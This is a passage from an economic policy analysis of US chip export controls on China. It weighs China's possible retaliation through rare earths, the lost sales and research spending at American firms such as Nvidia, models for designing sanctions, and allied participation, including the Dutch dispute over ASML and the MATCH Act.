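−Ω × log(1 − ω) ÷ (σ − 1)

Here *Ω* is the share of the target's spending that goes on the input, *ω* is the share of that spending controlled by the country applying the pressure, and *σ*, which must be above 1, measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. They find that American controls on China do concentrate on such chokepoints. China's choice of gallium and rare earths fits the same pattern. But *Ω* is tiny for both, so the formula would understate the damage to a factory that can't run without them.

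### The form of retaliation

A ban aimed only at the United States sends a clear signal and spares other customers, but traders in third countries can get around it. Worldwide licensing is harder to evade, and it is more flexible because officials can slow shipments without announcing anything. US officials complained in November 2026 that rare earth magnets were arriving more slowly and in smaller volumes than they had expected, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). A count of published measures would not include this kind of retaliation.

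China also has options outside minerals. Luck and Gray point to its large-scale production of transformers, which data centres need. In The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Brian Wong of Hong Kong University lists regulatory reviews and pressure on American companies' access to the Chinese market. The draft AI controls may add another option. In The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls as US trade truce* (2026), Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, describes them as a new way to restrict exports that gives Beijing more control over their levels and destinations. The controls seem unlikely to hurt American AI companies much, though, because those companies have strong models of their own and the draft exempts public open-source technology.

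### What retaliation costs China

Export restrictions reduce the exporter's own sales. *Export restrictions and trade in critical mineral green products for clean energy* (2025) estimates from 2009 to 2022 data that they reduced exports of critical minerals and related green products by 11.8% on average. The revenue lost on gallium is trivial because American imports of the metal are worth so little. Worldwide controls on batteries or magnets would cost Chinese manufacturers far more.

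China also risks losing its leverage if it imposes a ban, because a ban gives buyers a reason to pay for alternative supplies. Even a small alternative supply is worth a lot to a buyer. In the formula above, cutting China's share of a buyer's supply from 99% to 89% reduces China's power over that buyer by about half, since −log(0.01) is 4.6 and −log(0.11) is 2.2. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that on 17 November President Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce reliance on any single supplier of critical minerals. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* reports that he also said the United States would have all the rare earths it needs in ten months. His timeline looks optimistic given how long mines and refineries take to build, but if Beijing believed it, China would have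 a reason to use its leverage before losing it.

The United States can also retaliate. In October 2025 it threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods. In November 2026 it announced plans for a 20% tariff, a level already agreed with China, and warned it could double the rate if talks collapsed. Xi has political reasons to avoid such an escalation, because he faces a leadership congress in 2027.

Some Chinese companies gain from American controls. After the November rule, shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%, while shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell. Investors in SMIC expected more demand for domestic chips. China's own controls can also hurt Chinese firms. Shares in the robot maker Unitree fell by as much as 9.2% after the robot licences.

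Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told the Straits Times for its article on Xi's strategy that Beijing was waiting patiently to see what Washington decided. He said China's response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. Since that harm depends on how strictly the United States enforces the rule, the quiet weeks after 16 November are weak evidence that China will not retaliate.

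### Two readings of the truce

On one reading, China deterred the United States. Its mineral controls hurt enough in 2025 to make Washington back down, and the threat of new ones then constrained American policy. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which the United States refrained from new technology restrictions as long as China kept exporting minerals. If so, a new chip control would break that understanding, and China would be likely to retaliate.

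On the other reading, both governments held back because both had something to lose. China, like the United States, wanted lower tariffs and stable relations. Each suspended its harshest rules without repealing them, and they extended the suspensions at nearly the same time. On this view, a limited new control may draw only a limited response, as long as the leaders still value the wider deal.

The November rule counts against the strong form of the deterrence reading, since the United States issued a major chip control during the truce. But China may still have influenced what the United States chose not to restrict. The Affiliates Rule remained suspended, and Chinese companies could still apply to buy H200s. The idea of mutual restraint also has problems, because China drafted its AI controls during the truce and its Commerce Ministry accuses the US telecommunications regulator of taking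 more than 20 measures against China since Busan. Both sides seem to have avoided the most damaging steps while continuing to build up their controls.

An assessor can allow for both readings by making the probability of retaliation depend on what the United States does next. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move on chips goes further. Strict enforcement of the data centre rule or a return of the Affiliates Rule would therefore justify a higher probability than the data centre rule alone. China's suspensions of its own controls expire on 10 and 27 January 2027, and it could restore the controls by letting the suspensions lapse. Any count of retaliation should include such a lapse, even though China would have announced nothing new.

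## Counting lost sales, research spending and jobs at home

A chip control costs American companies sales even if China never retaliates. Economists can estimate the loss by comparing companies that a past control affected with similar unaffected companies, or by modelling the industry, removing the Chinese sales and calculating what else shrinks. Comparisons show what actually happened to companies, but only under existing controls. Models can cover controls not yet imposed, but the results depend heavily on whether the modeller assumes companies can find other customers.

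### What happened to companies that supplied listed Chinese firms

The main comparison comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It covers American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or on one of two smaller lists, one for military users and one for buyers that BIS could not verify. The researchers matched the 732 Chinese firms and institutions they collected from these lists to a commercial database of which companies supply which. They found 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which a listing affected an American supplier, involving 156 suppliers.

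The comparison group consists of American companies that also exported to China but had no customer on the lists, or none yet. Crosignani and colleagues compared each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after. They used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change at unaffected companies from the change at affected ones. If revenue fell by 5% at affected suppliers and rose by 4% at the others, for example, the estimated effect would be a loss of 9 percentage points. The results were:

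| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average level |
| Cash flow | Down by a fifth of its average level |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | No significant change |
| Term loans from banks | Down by nearly half |

Banks also charged affected suppliers higher interest margins and lent to them for shorter periods, though they did not reduce credit lines.

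Affected suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. Their total number of customers fell by about 13%. They gained no significant number in the United States, and the share of their customers in Europe or allied Asian countries did not rise. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese firms than they otherwise would have, probably partly because an American exporter can be liable if its customer passes the goods on to a listed firm. Affected suppliers formed fewer new relationships in China as well. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary by the same economists, puts the drop in new relationships at 60% to 68%, but the coefficients in the paper imply only about 40%. The larger figure seems to come from a sign error in converting the coefficients to percentages.

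The study has some limits as a guide to chip controls. In their analysis of company accounts, Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 suppliers whose shares reacted more to a later listing than to the first one. This may make the average effect look larger, although they report similar but noisier results with those suppliers included. They did not measure research spending. They also studied bans on selling to particular firms, mostly in telecommunications, transport and electronics, whereas the October 2022 rules cover the whole of China.

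### What a fall in share prices measures

The study's best-known result is a loss of $130 billion in market value. Crosignani and colleagues estimated how each supplier's shares normally move with the market, then used that relationship to predict how the shares would perform after a listing. In the 20 days after a listing, the average supplier's shares did 2.5% worse than predicted, which is equivalent to $857 million per company. Multiplying by 156 suppliers gives a little over $130 billion.

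The estimate is imprecise. In a quarter of the cases, the shares did at least 2.4% better than predicted. If all 250 cases were independent, the spread of results would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.8% for the average loss, or roughly $65 billion to $200 billion in total. The true interval is probably wider, because many suppliers reacted to the same listing.

The $130 billion estimate combines listings over 12 years, although CSIS's *Collateral Damage* attributes it to the announcement of 7 October 2022. CSIS separately reports that an index of 30 large chip companies fell 8% after that announcement and later recovered.

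A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to earn in all future years, with later profits discounted. The $130 billion is therefore a one-off total, and adding it to the profits lost in each later year would count the same loss twice. It may also include profits that investors expected companies to lose to further controls or to Chinese retaliation, which is a separate term in the net-benefit sum. The estimate excludes the wages of workers who lose their jobs and any gains to American competitors, and some of the loss fell on foreign shareholders.

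Share prices can also fall without any change in expected profits. In a later paper, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American mutual funds responded to the controls by selling shares in affected suppliers and other exporters to China, and that the suppliers' share prices later recovered. They suggest that the funds' sales may have temporarily pushed prices too low, or that investors may have wanted a higher return for holding shares that now seemed riskier. In the first case, the $130 billion overstates the damage. In the second, prices can fall even if a company loses no sales. A share that earns $8 a year forever is worth $100 to an investor who wants an 8% return, but only $97.56 to one who wants 8.2%. That 2.4% fall is about as large as the one in the original study. The falls in revenue and profit show that some of the damage was real, but the $130 billion is not a reliable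 measure of how much.

### ITIF's model of a complete break with China

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, by the policy analyst Trelysa Long, appeared in November 2025. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that takes donations from technology companies. The report does not name a funder, and it recommends keeping chip controls "to a minimum". Its main scenario is that American chip companies lose all their sales to China, which goes far beyond any existing control. The calculation uses 2024 figures, mostly from SIA, the chip industry's association:

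| Loss in the first year | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Chinese chip market of $151 billion × US share of 50.7% | $77 billion |
| Research spending | $77 billion × 17.7% of revenue | $14 billion |
| Jobs in the chip industry | $77 billion ÷ about $920,000 of revenue per employee | About 83,000 |
| Jobs elsewhere | 83,000 × 5.7 | Almost 500,000 |

The $14 billion is 24% of the industry's research spending. This percentage follows from the model's assumption that research stays at a fixed share of revenue. China accounted for 24% of American chip companies' revenue, so losing that revenue cuts research by 24% in the model. Industry jobs fall by 24% for the same reason.

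The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that American companies find no other buyers. ITIF divides their Chinese sales among foreign competitors, with $21 billion going to South Korean firms and $9 billion to Chinese ones, and assumes that these competitors can supply China without neglecting existing customers. But if Samsung and SK Hynix sent more memory chips to China, some of their customers elsewhere might turn to Micron. The New York Fed study gives ITIF's assumption some support, since the affected suppliers it examined failed to find new customers. However, those suppliers lost particular customers while their competitors carried on much as before. A complete break would force competitors to find tens of billions of dollars' worth of extra chips for China.

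ITIF also assumes that American companies have the same share of the Chinese market for every type of chip, which it admits is not true. This would mean they sold China $20 billion of memory in 2024, but Micron, by far the largest American memory maker, had worldwide revenue of only about $25 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. The error does not affect the $77 billion total, but it affects the estimate of who gains, because memory accounts for $16 billion of South Korea's $21 billion gain.

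ITIF considers it cautious to assume that research stays a fixed share of revenue, because companies tend to cut that share when revenue falls. That may be true of struggling companies, but not of Nvidia. Between the quarters ending in April 2025 and April 2026, Nvidia's research spending rose from about $4.0 billion to $6.3 billion, even though it fell from 9.1% to 7.7% of revenue. In the later quarter, Nvidia also spent about $20 billion buying back its own shares. With that much spare cash, it does not have to cut research when it loses Chinese sales.

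ITIF could not estimate how employment responds to revenue, so it assumed that the two fall in proportion. In the New York Fed study, an 8.6% fall in revenue went with a 6.6% fall in employment. Applying that ratio would lower ITIF's estimate of 83,000 lost jobs to about 64,000. The figure for jobs elsewhere is more doubtful, because it includes every job that chip sales support, even though many of those workers would find other work.

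But the model also leaves out a possible long-term cost, which could make its estimate too low. CSIS describes a worst case in which lower revenue means less research, which makes American chips less competitive and reduces revenue again. ITIF warns of the same danger, but its ten-year estimate of $91 billion in lost annual sales does not include it. The estimate only extends the first-year loss at a recent growth rate.

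ITIF's smaller scenarios are closer to actual policy. In one, losing a quarter of Chinese sales would reduce revenue by $19 billion and research spending by about $3 billion. An assessor should not add up the lost sales, research and jobs, because the loss *L* in the net-benefit sum already includes the company's lost profits, and companies pay for research and wages out of revenue. A cut in research adds to *L* only as far as the research would have benefited others, such as customers or other chip designers. A lost job adds to *L* only if the worker ends up unemployed or earning less.

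### What followed the Boston Consulting Group forecast

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which has also written about chip supply chains with SIA, ran a similar simulation in 2020. According to ITIF, BCG estimated that a complete break with China would cut American chip companies' research spending by $12 billion, or 30%, which implies that they were spending about $40 billion a year at the time. By 2024 they were spending $56 billion.

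This doesn't refute the forecast, which assumed a complete break, because American companies still supplied half of China's chips in 2024. A better test is BCG's forecast that if the United States merely kept its 2020 restrictions, American companies' share of the world chip market would fall by 8 percentage points, from 48%, within three to five years. The United States then tightened the restrictions considerably, yet the American share in 2024 was 50.4%.

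BCG may still have been right that the restrictions would reduce sales. It could not have foreseen the AI boom, which raised demand for the chips in which American companies lead. But other changes in the market can easily outweigh the effect of a control over five years, as BCG's forecast shows, and ITIF's ten-year figures have the same weakness.

### Whether research suffered

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at research spending directly. The study, which does not name a funder, covers the 30 American and allied companies that made up a leading chip-share index in September 2024. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, read the companies' earnings calls to work out which of them the controls had affected. He then compared spending in the two years before and after each control:

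| Control | Growth in research spending, affected companies | Growth, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's addition to the Entity List, May 2019 | About 30% | About 30% |
| Chip rules of October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

Schumacher found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. He acknowledges that the AI boom may explain the 2022 result, since the affected companies were largely those selling to AI data centres. Their spending might have grown by 80% without the rules, rather than 68%, and the comparison could not have shown this. The 2019 result is more informative because it predates the boom. Patent filings also grew faster at the affected companies after 2019, by 21% compared with 12%. However, the companies were chosen from a 2024 index, which excludes any that had shrunk too much by then to qualify.

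Other evidence is mixed. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, cites a study that found less innovation at American suppliers of restricted products. Bonnet and colleagues themselves estimate that four rounds of controls between 2020 and 2023 reduced American chip exports to China by 21%, but find no significant effect on exports of American chipmaking equipment. Chinese factories could still buy older tools that the controls did not cover. The chip estimate relies on customs records of goods leaving each country, so it misses most of Nvidia's sales, which ship from Asia.

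### Gross and net lost sales

Defenders argue that the controls cost Nvidia little, because AI chips are scarce and other customers will buy the ones China cannot. To test this, an assessor has to distinguish gross lost sales (the orders a control blocks) from net lost sales (the blocked orders minus the replacement orders).

Suppose a control blocks an order for 100,000 chips at $20,000 each, and each chip costs $6,000 to make. Gross lost sales are $2 billion. The net loss depends on how many of the chips the company can sell to someone else:

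| Situation | Net lost sales | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers take 90,000 at the same price | $0.2 billion | $0.14 billion |
| Other customers take 50,000 at $18,000 each | $1.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Nobody else wants them, and the company cancels production | $2 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Nobody else wants them, and the company has already made them | $2 billion | $2 billion |

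The lost profit, the part that counts towards *L*, ranges from $140 million to $2 billion for the same blocked order. A model like ITIF's would start from the full $2 billion in every row. With research at 17.7% of revenue, it would predict a $354 million cut, compared with $35 million if it used the net loss in the top row.

A sale elsewhere offsets a lost Chinese order only if a shortage of something like factory capacity or memory would have kept the company from filling both orders. Otherwise, the company would have made both sales, and the control cost it the whole Chinese order.

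### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia's accounts provide a partial test. The annual figures below come from *Segment Information* (2026), a note in its annual accounts, and the half-year figures from Nvidia (2026):

| Period | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
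| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Half-year to July 2025 | $13.6 billion | $90.8 billion | 15% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

These figures count sales by the location of the direct customer's headquarters, as Nvidia has done since late 2025. The 13% share for 2024 mentioned earlier uses its previous method, so combining the two would give the wrong trend. Neither method shows where the chips end up. A Chinese company may install its chips abroad, and a sale to a Malaysian data centre does not count as Chinese even if a Chinese company rents all the computing power. The figures also include products other than AI chips, such as graphics cards for games. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia (2026) shipped $4.6 billion worth of Hopper data-centre chips, which include the H20 and H200, to China. It shipped none in the same quarter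 of 2026, but its total Chinese revenue in that quarter was still $4.6 billion.

Nvidia's total revenue grew by $87 billion between the two half-years, while its Chinese revenue fell by only $1.2 billion. Most of that growth would probably have happened anyway, so it does not prove that other customers bought the chips that China could not. The resale argument depends on whether Nvidia was short of supply, and there is good evidence that it was. When Nvidia (2025) announced its results in November 2025, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that cloud GPUs were "sold out". A year later, quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion, and finance chief Colette Kress said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

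The estimate of lost sales depends heavily on whether Nvidia could have supplied more chips. Suppose China had kept its 19% share of Nvidia's revenue in the half-year to July 2026. If Nvidia could have made the extra chips without turning away other customers, its Chinese revenue would have been about $39 billion instead of $12 billion, so the net loss of sales was $27 billion. If it was already selling every chip it could get made, Chinese orders would have displaced others, and the net loss was close to zero. The evidence of shortage suggests that the loss was much nearer to zero than to $27 billion.

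Chinese demand might also have let Nvidia charge more. But customers headquartered in the United States provided 70% of its revenue in that half-year, so most of the extra profit would have come from other American companies. The country as a whole therefore lost less than Nvidia did.

The H20 is the clearest exception to the resale argument, because customers outside China had better options. The licence requirement of April 2025 left Nvidia with chips and orders for parts that it could not use. It expected to lose $5.5 billion but took a charge of $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some materials. By October 2025, it had earned only about $50 million from H20s sold under licence (Nvidia, 2025). The case resembles the bottom row of the example and suggests that a sudden rule costs more than one that gives companies time to sell their stock.

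American controls do not account for all of Nvidia's lost sales in China. The United States began to license small numbers of H200s for China in February 2026, but by late April Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would allow any imports. If China would have kept the chips out anyway, a US ban on them does not reduce Nvidia's sales.

The resale argument is also weaker over longer periods, because supply can grow. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $390 billion at the end of October. If Nvidia had also expected large Chinese orders, it might have committed to more, and its suppliers might have built more factories. A control can therefore reduce how many chips Nvidia sells over several years, even if it sells every chip it has this year. And if the AI boom ends before those commitments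 do, Nvidia will have surplus chips that it cannot sell in one of its largest markets.

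## Comparing the harm to each side and the effect of allies

A chip control reduces Nvidia's revenue and Chinese developers' computing power, which have no common unit. To compare these losses, economists put both countries into the same model of world trade. They start from an international input-output table and remove the trade that the control would stop. They then let buyers and sellers in the model look for replacements, and calculate how much each country still produces. They express each loss as a percentage of that country's economy.

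*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) estimates how much each side would lose if all trade between two countries were banned, using data on 80 economies. It assumes that 10% of the banned trade continues anyway and that firms find new partners for 70% of the rest. Under a ban on trade between the United States and China, China would lose 1.37% of its economic activity and the United States 0.56%, so China's loss would be about 2.4 times as large. If firms replaced only 40% of the lost trade instead of 70%, both losses would roughly double but the ratio between them would hardly change, which makes the ratio more reliable than the size of the losses.

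In the model of a complete break, about three-fifths of China's loss comes from losing customers, above all American households that buy its consumer goods, while most of the American loss comes from missing inputs. A chip control would reverse this pattern, because the United States would lose customers and China would lose inputs. An assessor therefore needs a method that starts from the controlled product.

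### Which products to ban

*On the Design of Effective Sanctions* (Hausmann, Schetter and Yıldırım, 2023) presents a method for ranking exports to Russia by how much banning each product would damage the Russian economy. It uses the roughly 5,000 product categories in customs statistics. A ban does the most damage when the target country spends a lot on the product, gets most of it from the countries imposing the ban, and can't easily replace it.

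The first step is to estimate the price rise. Let *s* be the banning countries' share of the target's supply, including what the target makes itself, and *σ* the elasticity of substitution between suppliers. Once the banned versions are unobtainable, the ratio of the new price to the old one is:

P′ ÷ P = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

This is an effective price, which also counts the loss from settling for a version that suits the buyer less well. The second step converts it into a loss of GDP. With *p* for the natural logarithm of the price ratio, the loss as a share of GDP is roughly:

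λ × [p + ½ × (1 − θ) × p²]

Here *λ* is the target's spending on the product as a share of GDP, and *θ* measures how easily buyers can use other inputs instead. The formula includes a squared term because buyers who can't switch spend a growing share of their money on the product as its price rises. The ½ comes from the derivation in the paper's appendix. The main text omits it, which would make the calculated losses larger.

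Dividing the loss by the value of the exports that the banning countries give up shows how much damage each dollar does. The table uses the values with which Hausmann and colleagues illustrate their formula, *σ* = 5 and *θ* = 0.2, and adds a column for products that are harder to replace:

| Banning countries' share of supply | Price rise if σ = 5 | Price rise if σ = 2 | Target's loss per dollar of exports given up, if σ = 5 |
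|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 100% | $0.37 |
| 80% | 50% | 400% | $0.58 |
| 95% | 111% | 1,900% | $1.02 |

Raising the banning countries' share of supply from 50% to 95% less than doubles the exports they give up, but it makes the target's total loss about five times as large. The loss rises steeply because it depends on how much supply is left. An increase from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth of the target's remaining supply, while an increase from 95% to 96% removes a fifth.

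The median product in the Russian data has an elasticity of about 9, so a good with an elasticity of 5 is already harder than usual to replace. AI chips may be closer to 2, because a developer whose software relies on CUDA can't swap an Nvidia chip for a Huawei one as easily as a builder can change steel suppliers.

The formula needs two adjustments before an assessor can apply it to chips. First, chips and chipmaking tools last for years, so a ban takes effect slowly. Hausmann and colleagues suggest scaling down the effect according to how much of the whole stock's work new purchases do. If they do a quarter of it, a ban by countries with a 95% share raises the effective price by 21% at first, instead of 111%.

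The ranking also measures damage to the whole economy, which is rarely the aim of a chip control. For Russia, the top three products were mid-sized cars, medicines and parts for car bodies. A control on AI chips could do little damage to China's GDP and still achieve its purpose, so the formula can't measure *V*, the value of delaying the rival. It is more useful for showing how the effect of a ban depends on which countries join it.

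### The results for Russia

By mid-October 2022 the European Union and the United States had restricted exports of about 44% of product categories to Russia, but fewer than half of those categories were on both lists. Both tended to restrict products that Russia imported in large amounts. Beyond that, Hausmann and colleagues found no systematic relation between the restrictions and their own criterion.

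*On the Design of Effective Sanctions* (Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim, 2024) puts the restrictions on Russia into a model of 18 countries and country groups. The published version reports that Russia's welfare loss was typically about 100 times as large as the sanctioning countries', and that better coordination and targeting would have raised Russia's loss by about 80% with little or no extra loss for the sanctioning countries.

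The 2023 draft put that gain at 60%. If all the sanctioning countries had adopted the EU's list, Russia would have lost about 0.9% of its income. Banning the same value of exports, but choosing the products by the criterion, would have raised the loss to about 1.2%. The costs were uneven among the sanctioners. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania traded so much with Russia that their proportional loss was about a tenth of Russia's.

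### Why the ratio would be lower for China

The hundredfold ratio compares percentage losses. In dollars, Russia's loss in the draft was only about two to five times the sanctioners' combined loss, and the rest of the ratio reflects the sanctioners' larger economies. Itskhoki and Ribakova, in *The Economics of Sanctions*, give the rule that if a coalition's economy is *n* times as large as the target's, its proportional loss is *n* times smaller.

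At market exchange rates, the American economy is only about one and a half times as large as China's. If a chip ban cost China two to five times as many dollars as it cost the United States, China's loss as a share of its economy would be about three to eight times the American one. A larger coalition would raise the ratio, but no coalition would be as large relative to China as the one against Russia was.

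Retaliation could reduce the ratio further. Hausmann and colleagues leave retaliation out of their model, although they note that a Russian gas cut-off could add greatly to Europe's costs. In the model, the sanctioners lose about 0.01% of their income. The USGS estimates that a Chinese samarium cut-off would cost the United States 0.016% of GDP, so if a chip control also cost it 0.01%, retaliation with this one mineral would more than double the total US loss.

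The Russian estimates also assume that no banned goods arrive through third countries. In practice, Russia's import share fell by almost half at first, but its trade returned to the pre-war level within a year, according to Itskhoki and Ribakova. Russia bought more from China, Turkey and former Soviet countries, including some Western products that traders had rerouted.

Leakage weakens a ban most when the banning countries control nearly all of the supply. Suppose a tenth of the banned goods still get through at the old price. With *σ* = 5, this leakage reduces the price rise only from 19% to 16% if the banning countries' share is 50%, but from 111% to 62% if their share is 95%, because the smuggled goods nearly triple the remaining supply. Smugglers charge more than the old price, so the real effect would be smaller. But *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) cites an estimate that chips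 smuggled in 2024 made up 6% to 10% of China's AI computing capacity, which is a serious leak for an otherwise nearly complete ban.

### Power as a threatened loss

A country that can impose a large loss on another may get what it wants by threatening to do so. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) defines power as the ability to make a foreign firm or government do something it would otherwise refuse. A powerful country can demand no more than the target would lose if the country withdrew its goods, because the target would do better to refuse a demand that would hurt it more.

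The target can reduce this power by preparing a substitute in advance. Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year with a foreign country's inputs and $60 million without them. It would accept demands that cost it up to $40 million. If it spends $10 million a year on a domestic substitute, it earns $90 million with the foreign inputs and $75 million without:

| Millions of dollars a year | No substitute | Substitute | No substitute, but the foreign country limits its demands |
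|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's earnings before any demand | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Most the foreign country can demand | 40 | 15 | 24 |
| What the firm keeps | 60 | 75 | 76 |

The firm pays for the substitute because it then keeps $75 million instead of $60 million, even though this leaves the two sides together $10 million worse off. If the foreign country could commit to demanding no more than $24 million, the firm would keep $76 million and have no reason to pay for the substitute. The foreign country would also gain, getting $24 million instead of $15 million.

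Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) derive the same results for the world economy in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. Countries that expect pressure subsidise their own alternatives and restrict foreign inputs. Each ignores how its departure makes the shared system less useful to everyone else, so together they give up too much trade. In the simplest version of the model, every country abandons the dominant supplier completely. In practice a partial move may be enough, because even a small alternative supply greatly weakens a dominant supplier.

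There is some evidence that targets respond in this way. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses company earnings calls to show that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by increasing research at home. It also describes how Russia developed its own payment system after the sanctions of 2014, which softened the effect of the financial sanctions of 2022.

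The theory applies better to a threatened ban than to one already in force. By withholding its best chips, the United States has already imposed the loss, so it can win a concession only by offering to lift the control. A promise of restraint also conflicts with the aim of denying China advanced AI. But the theory helps explain why Chinese companies might invest in domestic chips even when Nvidia may legally sell to them. A buyer that saw Washington block the H20 and then allow it again in 2025 has good reason to pay for a substitute, so a reversible control may speed up China's chip industry almost as much as a permanent one.

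### What allies add

American and allied firms together control about 90% of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to Camba. Suppose American firms supplied half of China's tools and allied firms another 40%. With *σ* = 5, an American ban alone would raise China's effective price by 19%, and a joint ban would raise it by 78%. Although allied firms would supply less than half of the banned tools, their joining the ban would account for most of the price increase.

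The United States has no domestic alternative to ASML's lithography machines, so to restrict their sale it has to persuade the Dutch government or use its jurisdiction over the American parts inside them. The last country to join also has a strong bargaining position, because its participation adds the most to the controls' effect.

Allies have more to lose from a conflict with China than the United States does. Bhattathiripad and Veetil estimate what a complete break in trade with China would cost some of them:

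| Economy | Main role in AI chip supply | Its loss of economic activity | China's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Makes and packages processors | 7.43% | 0.63% |
| South Korea | Makes high-bandwidth memory | 5.55% | 0.86% |
| Japan | Makes chipmaking equipment | 2.57% | 0.89% |
| United States | Designs chips and makes equipment | 0.56% | 1.37% |

A chip control would cost these economies far less than a complete break, so the table is more useful as a guide to how exposed they are to retaliation. China would lose proportionally more than the United States in a break between them, but in a break between China and Taiwan, Taiwan would lose about 12 times as large a share of its economy as China would. If China wants to weaken the coalition, it can therefore threaten an ally at less risk to itself than it can threaten the United States. In the model, a break with the United States would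 cost South Korea 3.26% and Japan 1.91%, and a break with China would cost each of them more.

Some of the direct costs to allies may be small while AI hardware is scarce. SK Hynix and Samsung can probably find other buyers for most of the high-bandwidth memory they can't sell to China, and TSMC has other customers. These costs would rise if demand for AI chips fell.

### The dispute over ASML

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would test how much harm an ally will accept. It would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to tighten their own controls on chipmaking tools, after which the United States would restrict their products itself. The bill covers servicing as well as sales and extends to immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type, some versions of which ASML can still sell to China. In November 2026, lawmakers were considering adding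 the bill to the annual defence bill.

The Dutch government rejected the bill that month. It considers such US control over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that "we will not simply be told what to do" (Bakolia, *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*). He said the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce the law if it passed, and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

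IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That equals roughly 0.7% of Dutch GDP but only about 0.03% of American GDP. IO+ also reports a Dutch complaint that Nvidia receives exemptions while ASML faces tighter limits. The complaint has some merit, since the United States began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in 2026.

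The net loss would be smaller than $9 billion. China's share of ASML's revenue was 33% in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026, mainly because sales elsewhere have grown fast. ASML also has trouble meeting demand, according to Bakolia, so it could sell some of the blocked machines elsewhere or use the capacity to make others. But it can't shift the income from servicing machines already in China to other customers. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that a servicing ban could reduce ASML's revenue by 14% to 15%, which would have been nearly €5 billion in 2025.

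A servicing ban would probably hurt China more than a ban on new sales alone. Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled tools and would have time to buy more before a 150-day deadline, but they can't stockpile the skills of ASML's engineers in the same way. IO+ reports that without servicing, yields (the share of usable chips on each wafer) would start to decline within 12 to 18 months. An assessor should therefore estimate the effects of the two bans separately.

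The bill would pressure the Dutch government first, and ASML if the government refused. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) analyses the choice between targeting a government and targeting a company. A company is often the easier target, because it considers its own losses and largely ignores the consequences for the rest of its country. A government is harder to influence, but it can control firms that the powerful country can't reach directly. That advantage matters less for ASML, because the company already depends on American parts.

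ASML's lost revenue is not part of *L*, but it affects the net benefit if the Dutch respond by enforcing other controls less strictly or refusing to join new ones. By April 2026, 12 countries had joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology and minerals. *How Denial Funds the Capacity it is Meant to Block* (Martín Espejo, 2026) lists Japan and South Korea as members, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan. An assessor who assumes full allied cooperation should also calculate the net benefit without it. If the Dutch stayed out, the United States would bear most of the same costs for a much smaller delay.

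### Whose leverage lasts longer

The outcome of a long contest depends on how fast each side can replace what the other withholds. Camba argues that American leverage over chips will outlast Chinese leverage over rare earths, partly because chips keep improving. A Texas refinery that produces pure dysprosium fully replaces a Chinese supplier, but a Chinese company that matches this year's Nvidia chip will be behind again when the next one appears.

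Camba lists new rare-earth projects in Australia, Canada, Norway and the United States, and expects them to weaken China's position significantly if they reach their planned capacity by the early 2030s. Japan also found other suppliers and paid for new plants after a dispute with China in 2010. Progress will be slower for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which are hard to separate and have small markets. Both are high on USGS's list of modelled losses, so China may keep its leverage longest over some of the elements whose loss would do the most damage.

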